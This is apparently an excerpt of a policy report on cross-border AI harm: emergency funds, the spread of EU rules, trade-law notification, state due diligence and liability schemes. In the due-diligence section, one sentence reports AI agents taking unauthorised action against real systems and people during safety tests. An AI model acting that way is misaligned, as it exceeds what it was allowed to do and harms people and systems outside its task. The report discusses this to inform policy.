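A country without its own specialists can call the company, but the company may serve larger customers first. The country can also ask friendly governments for help, as Costa Rica did in 2022 when ransomware disrupted its finance ministry and later its public health system. Foreign experts and companies helped during the emergency. In March 2023, almost a year after the first attack, the United States announced $25 million to strengthen Costa Rica's cyber defences. That money could help prevent another disaster, but it came too late to pay for the initial response.

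The EU has a faster arrangement, the Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private companies under contract to help with serious incidents, with a budget of €36 million over three years. EU countries can request help, as can some non-members that take part in the EU's digital funding programme. Most countries cannot, and the companies may know more about ransomware than about faulty AI agents. Regional centres and shared laboratories, which Wilkinson and colleagues recommend for countries with few specialists, could fill some of the gap.

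A shared fund could pay for the first response. Suppose 20 countries maintain a small emergency office for $3 million a year and expect four missions at $500,000 each. The annual total is $5 million, or $250,000 per country if they pay equally. If the five richest cover 70%, they pay $700,000 each and the other fifteen pay $100,000 each. Even $100,000 may be too much for the poorest members, so development banks could pay their share.

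A bad AI incident could require many more missions than usual. If one faulty update hit ten members at once, the fund would need ten teams and $5 million for missions alone, when it had budgeted for only four teams that year. Reserve money wouldn't help if every specialist was already busy. One central team should therefore diagnose the shared fault and send the same instructions to all ten countries, so that visiting teams are needed only at hospitals that can't carry out the instructions themselves.

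Governments can also include crisis help in their contracts with AI companies. A group of small countries could require a company to answer their emergency calls as quickly as those of its largest customers and to provide a restricted mode at no extra charge. The fund would still be necessary if the company collapsed or refused to cooperate. It should pay for urgent help without first deciding who was at fault, and its members can try to recover the money later.

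## What a country owes others for harm its AI policies or systems cause

A fund that pays for emergency help will seek repayment from whoever caused the harm, and victims will seek compensation. What they can claim depends partly on whether a policy or an AI system caused the harm. A government seldom owes foreigners money for the effects of a lawful AI policy, though it may owe their governments notice and a chance to object. When an AI system injures people abroad, its maker may owe them damages, and the maker's home government may have broken international law if it took too little care to prevent the harm.

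### How strict rules spread

The "Brussels effect" is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU. Some of this spread is a direct legal effect, because the AI Act binds foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes this from cases in which companies or governments adopt EU standards for other reasons. A company might do so because running one product costs less than running two.

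*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes two conditions that make this likely. It must be hard for companies to move their business out of the EU, and hard or expensive for them to sell one version there and another elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides of the dispute over whether splitting products is expensive for AI companies. A trained model can stay the same everywhere while the paperwork changes, so a company could give hospitals in Paris a full risk assessment and hospitals in Nairobi almost nothing. But the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market would be costly. If both points are right, people outside the EU will get safer frontier models but not the documents that would help them judge an ordinary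 AI product.

The best-known evidence for a Brussels effect in AI is weaker than it appears. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act in their governance disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. The figure comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Only 13% of them had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act, so the 47% amounts to about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. Companies that cite the Act also may not have changed their products.

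Some evidence also counts against the Brussels Effect. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services. In 2024 Meta withheld a new family of AI models from the EU. Few governments have copied the AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed similar laws and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting comparable frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, shares the Act's focus on risky uses but is less strict.

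The EU has also given others less to copy by postponing its rules for high-risk AI. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit have been delayed to December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products will not apply until 2 August 2028, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), by the European Parliament's research service. European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that companies need, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a think-tank report supported by Amazon and Microsoft among others, explains that the EU had hoped to spread its approach partly through those standards.

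The amendments were partly a retreat, but they also added the ban on "nudifier" apps and, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, restrictions on AI-generated child abuse material. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says they only bought time. The delay also affects organizations abroad. For example, a bank in Serbia that planned to rely on its supplier's EU risk assessment may now have to wait for it until the end of 2027.

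Strict rules can harm people abroad too. Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, argues that exported EU rules hold back technology companies in poorer countries. This is most plausible where a government copies the rules but lacks the staff to apply them. A small company with no European customers doesn't have to follow the AI Act itself.

### Where lax rules send the harm

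Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that weaker rules apply to it. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes a sequence in which a government regulates companies' conduct on its territory, and each company complies, evades the rule or leaves. The government then tolerates the evasion or extends its rule across borders. The article argues that this forces a choice between two risks. National rules that stop at the border invite arbitrage, while rules that reach abroad can leave companies facing different demands from every country.

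Most of the evidence comes from outside AI. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines sales of digital tokens after July 2017, when the US securities regulator signalled that it might treat some of them as securities. Sellers could move to Europe cheaply because anyone could buy tokens online. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that taxes on data centres will push computing towards places with lower taxes unless jurisdictions act together. Both papers show why a company might move, but neither measures how many AI companies have done so.

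Companies' threats to leave over regulation are weak evidence that they will. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to go. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that fear of losing the AI race leads governments to abandon useful safeguards. He cites a 2017 review which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That finding is only partly reassuring for AI, because a software business is much easier to move than a factory.

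An AI company can benefit from weak rules without moving its headquarters by choosing where to launch first. Worldcoin, which Sam Altman co-founded to help people prove they are human, scanned the irises of hundreds of thousands of Kenyans in exchange for digital tokens that it did not offer to Americans. Kenya suspended the project in August 2023, and a Kenyan court later ordered the company to delete the data. One case can't show how common this is. There may also be little strict regulation for AI developers to escape. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Of these jurisdictions, only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

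### Checking a policy before it takes effect

A government can find many of these effects before it acts. Aaronson compares the EU, which offers computing power through its "AI factories" only to European organisations, with Japan, which opened its national data-sharing scheme to foreign companies. Both want to strengthen domestic AI, so excluding foreigners isn't always necessary. She thinks programmes like the EU's may distort trade even though nobody designed them to.

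Aaronson also finds that AI nationalism can alienate two groups of countries that rarely get a say. Developing countries need AI to compete but must buy it from the countries that subsidise it most, and small open economies such as Australia and the Netherlands worry about depending on a few American companies. She describes her cases as selective and doesn't estimate the size of the harm, so a ministry has to do that for its own policy.

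Suppose country A wants to let its hospitals buy an AI diagnostic tool only if a laboratory in A has tested it.

| Question | What officials should find out | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | Suppliers, users and bystanders abroad, country by country | 12 suppliers in five countries, and patients in B whose main supplier might close |
| How large is the effect? | A low, middle and high estimate, and the worst-hit country's share | $35 million a year in the middle estimate, with $20 million falling on B |
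| Is there a less harmful option? | Another way to reach the same goal | Accept tests from approved laboratories abroad |
| Whom should A consult? | Governments, companies and users, while the text can still change | All five governments, the suppliers and hospitals in B |

The next table compares the two options, in millions of dollars a year.

| Option | Benefit to A | Cost to A | Cost abroad | Result for A | Result for everyone |
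|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test only in A | 40 | 10 | 35 | +30 | −5 |
| Accept approved foreign laboratories | 38 | 12 | 6 | +26 | +20 |

Country A would prefer to test at home, but accepting foreign tests costs it only $4 million and saves other countries $29 million. If Country B accepted A's tests in return and this saved A's exporters more than $4 million, A would also gain overall.

Officials should run the same check when they repeal, delay or decline to make a rule, because people abroad may rely on that rule. In March 2026, for example, the White House asked Congress to stop American states from making AI developers liable for other people's misuse of their models, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. A foreign victim of such misuse might have planned to sue under a state law that makes developers liable.

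Environmental law offers a precedent for consulting other countries early. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a government planning a large project such as a dam must notify the countries the project may seriously affect no later than it tells its own public. No treaty requires this for AI policy in general, but a ministry could publish a two-page check of effects abroad with each draft policy and let foreign governments correct its figures.

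### What trade law already requires

Part of this duty already exists for goods. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member must notify other members of a draft technical rule that may significantly affect their trade and doesn't follow an international standard. It must explain the rule's purpose, provide the text on request, allow reasonable time for comments and take them into account. Members have agreed that 60 days is the normal minimum for comments, and that at least six months should usually pass between publishing a rule and applying it. The rule can't restrict trade more than its legitimate purpose requires. The EU notified its draft AI Act under the agreement in 2021.

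The agreement covers AI in a car or a medical scanner. A chatbot sold over the internet is probably a service, and for services governments usually have to report new laws only once a year, and only in sectors they have agreed to open. The notice mainly helps companies that want to sell into a country, and does little for people abroad who will use its exports.

Security concerns can remove or weaken the duty in three ways. In an urgent case involving safety, health, the environment or national security, a government can skip the advance notice, but it must notify members as soon as it adopts the rule and still consider their comments. It can also withhold information if it considers the release contrary to its essential security interests. The main agreement on trade in goods also lets a member break the usual rules when it considers this necessary for its essential security in listed situations,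 such as those involving war, military supplies or an "emergency in international relations". Governments rely on this exception to defend export controls such as those on chips.

WTO panels and the United States disagree over how far a government can decide for itself what counts as security. In 2019 a panel ruling on Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods in transit held that panels can check whether an emergency exists. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States maintains that no panel can judge its security interests, and it appealed to a WTO body that has been unable to hear cases since 2019. A determined government can therefore invoke security without much legal risk. It can still tell its partners, on the day it does so, which products the rule covers and when it takes effect, since exporters will have to know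 that anyway.

### Due diligence, from a smelter to software

A government has greater obligations under international law when activity on its territory injures people abroad. It must exercise due diligence, which means taking reasonable care that activity under its control does not seriously harm other states. A state that takes such care is not in breach merely because harm occurred.

The rule is usually traced to a privately owned metal smelter at Trail, in western Canada, whose fumes damaged farms across the border in the United States. Canada agreed to arbitration and paid $350,000 for damage up to 1932. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it ruled that a state may not allow its territory to be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also ordered limits on the smelter's emissions to prevent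 further damage.

In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania knew about mines in its waters that had damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The court held that controlling the territory did not prove that Albania knew. But because Britain couldn't investigate there freely, the court let it rely on indirect evidence, and found that Albania must have known and should have warned the ships. A government harmed by a foreign AI model would face a similar problem, since the company and its home state hold most of the evidence.

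In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN expert body, set out states' duties in its articles on preventing transboundary harm. A state should require authorisation for hazardous activities, assess the risk first, and notify the countries likely to be affected. It should normally wait up to six months for their reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity. The articles cover activities with a high chance of significant harm or a low chance of disastrous harm, a description that would fit frontier models. The state can withhold security and industrial secrets but must in good faith share what it can.

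How the articles apply to AI is uncertain. They are not a treaty, although courts treat parts of them as established law, and they cover only harm through "physical consequences". An AI system that makes a chemical plant leak would fit this description well, but one that spreads lies or empties bank accounts probably wouldn't. Governments also disagree about whether a binding duty of care covers harmful computer activity. Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established such a duty, while France and the Netherlands accept it.

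### A company's model that injures patients abroad

Suppose a company in country A runs a model that advises hospitals in country B on medicine doses. After an update, the model recommends some overdoses, and patients are hurt. The company's conduct doesn't automatically count as A's. A would be directly responsible if it had ordered or controlled the company's actions, or if one of its own agencies had run the model. Otherwise, B has to show that A failed to take reasonable care.

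B would start with what A knew. If A's regulator received a test report in March that showed the overdoses, A knew enough to act. If nobody sent a report, B can ask why A didn't require one, because a state can't easily excuse itself by choosing not to look. Some dangers are already public. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. A government with frontier developers would now struggle to call such behaviour unforeseeable.

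A's control over the model depends on how the company supplied it. If it ran on the company's servers, A could have ordered the company to restore the earlier version. If the company had published the weights, A's main chance to prevent harm was before publication. A gap in A's own laws would be a poor defence, since a state can't use domestic law to excuse a breach of international law. B could recover less if its own hospitals had stopped asking pharmacists to check doses.

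Reasonable care would probably have included requiring tests before the update, ordering a correction once the March report arrived, and warning B within days. A court would expect more from a rich country with a specialist AI institute than from a poor one. If A did all this and the company faked its test results, A probably met its duty even though patients were hurt, and the patients would have to claim compensation from the company.

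A breach doesn't guarantee compensation either. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed in its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. The court awarded no compensation for that failure because it couldn't conclude that the killings would have been stopped if Serbia had tried. B would likewise have to show that an order from A in March would have reached B's hospitals in time.

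### Making someone pay without proving fault

Patients need a way to get compensation that doesn't depend on one state winning a case against another. Tran identifies several features of compensation systems in other dangerous industries that AI rules could borrow. Strict liability makes someone pay without proof of carelessness. Channelling sends all claims to one party, so victims don't have to work out which company was responsible. Compulsory insurance and shared funds ensure that money is available. The table compares three existing systems.

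| | Nuclear power in much of western Europe | Space objects | Oil tankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main treaties | Paris and Brussels conventions | 1972 Liability Convention | 1992 liability and fund conventions |
| Who pays first | Reactor operator | The launching state, even for a private rocket | Ship's owner |
| Is proof of fault needed? | No | No for damage on the ground or to aircraft; yes for damage in space | No |
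| Cap | At least €700 million from the operator; public money raises the total to €1.5 billion | None | About $280 million, or $1 billion in countries that joined an extra fund |
| Insurance | Compulsory | Left to national law | Compulsory for larger cargoes |
| Who can claim | Victims, usually in the country of the accident | States only | Victims, in the country where the damage occurred |

Nuclear liability law began as a way to attract investors. American companies hesitated to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them, so in 1957 Congress capped what they could owe. Private insurance covered about $60 million per accident, and the government promised $500 million more. Caps protect an industry as much as its victims, and they can leave much of the victims' losses uncompensated. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, claims came to more than €1 billion,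 but only about €172 million was available under the oil-spill compensation treaties.

Channelling would be harder for AI. A reactor operator is a large company that controls the site, whereas the company that sells a medical chatbot may be a start-up that can't see inside the foreign model it uses. Tran warns that strict liability could overwhelm such companies or slow the development of useful products. When governments drafted the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria also objected that channelling lets careless suppliers escape liability. For AI, governments could channel claims to whoever can change the model, which is usually the developer if the model runs on the developer's servers. The developer could then recover money from a hospital or start-up that misused the model.

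A no-fault fund would be simpler for patients. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an international scheme compensated people in poorer countries for serious vaccine injuries without a lawsuit, even where courts were weak. Tran doubts that governments should underwrite a similar scheme for AI. Vaccines protected the public, whereas AI companies mostly work for profit, and taxpayers could cover the losses while shareholders kept the gains. She sees a stronger case when a government uses the AI or helps develop it. She does not recommend a specific design, but expects any workable system to combine several layers.

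The system for compensating oil spill victims is probably the best starting point. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance the fund, and victims can claim at home without waiting for a government to admit responsibility. Ports can easily enforce the rule that tankers carry insurance by turning away those without it. A country could similarly refuse to let an uninsured AI company sell to its hospitals. But each company's contribution to the oil fund depends on how many tonnes it receives, which is easy to count. AI has no agreed equivalent, though revenue from high-risk uses might serve.

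### When nobody can prove the cause

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to prove cause. Suppose hospitals in B normally see 800 harmful reactions to medicines a year, and see 1,000 in the year they use the model. If nothing else changed, the model caused about 200 of the 1,000. The chance that it caused any one patient's reaction is then about 20%, and many courts require a chance above 50%. In those courts all 1,000 patients would lose, even though the company's model had injured about 200 of them.

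A court or fund could instead pay every patient 20% of their loss. If each lost $50,000, the company would pay $10,000 to each of 1,000 people. The $10 million total would equal the harm its model caused, but the 200 patients the model injured would each receive much too little. The usual rule can also make the company pay too much. If 400 injuries were normal, the chance that the model caused any one patient's injury would be 60%, and the company would owe $50 million for $30 million of harm. Both methods need reliable figures from before the model was in use, so hospitals should start recording them when they buy it.

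Courts can also shift part of the burden of proof. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and a judge can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect likely caused the harm, the judge can presume that it did unless the company disproves it. When the maker is outside the EU, victims can often claim compensation from its importer or representative there. Other countries could copy that last rule without waiting for a treaty.

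### When a state refuses the claim

Lawsuits in foreign courts often fail before the court considers what caused the harm. After a gas leak at an American-owned factory killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, US judges sent the victims' cases back to India. A claim between states is no easier, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both sides accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general.

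Even the strongest liability rule has produced little compensation. In January 1978, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. The Soviet Union was clearly the launching state, and Canada didn't have to prove fault. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without accepting liability. After Chernobyl, no country made a formal claim against the Soviet Union.

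Rival states sometimes pay for harm when they can avoid admitting guilt. For the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and agreed to pay $28 million for the building. It called the payment to the victims voluntary and accepted no legal responsibility. China paid $2.87 million for damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings. An agreement on AI incidents could set terms for such payments in advance, including a fixed sum for urgent medical care and a promise not to treat payment as an admission of guilt. Tran expects US-Chinese rivalry to make broader agreements on liability difficult.

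Money already in the victims' country is the best protection against refusal. B could require any company selling AI to its hospitals to hold insurance there that pays patients directly. Tran reports that insurers at Lloyd's of London have begun to offer cover for some losses from AI. Insurers will probably exclude the worst disasters or cap payouts for them, and suppliers may avoid a small country that requires too much cover. Neighbouring countries could set a joint requirement so that a company needs only one policy for all of them. An insurance requirement for sellers may not cover a model that someone has downloaded for free and changed, because there may be no seller to insure, so B's hospitals would need to buy their own insurance for those cases.
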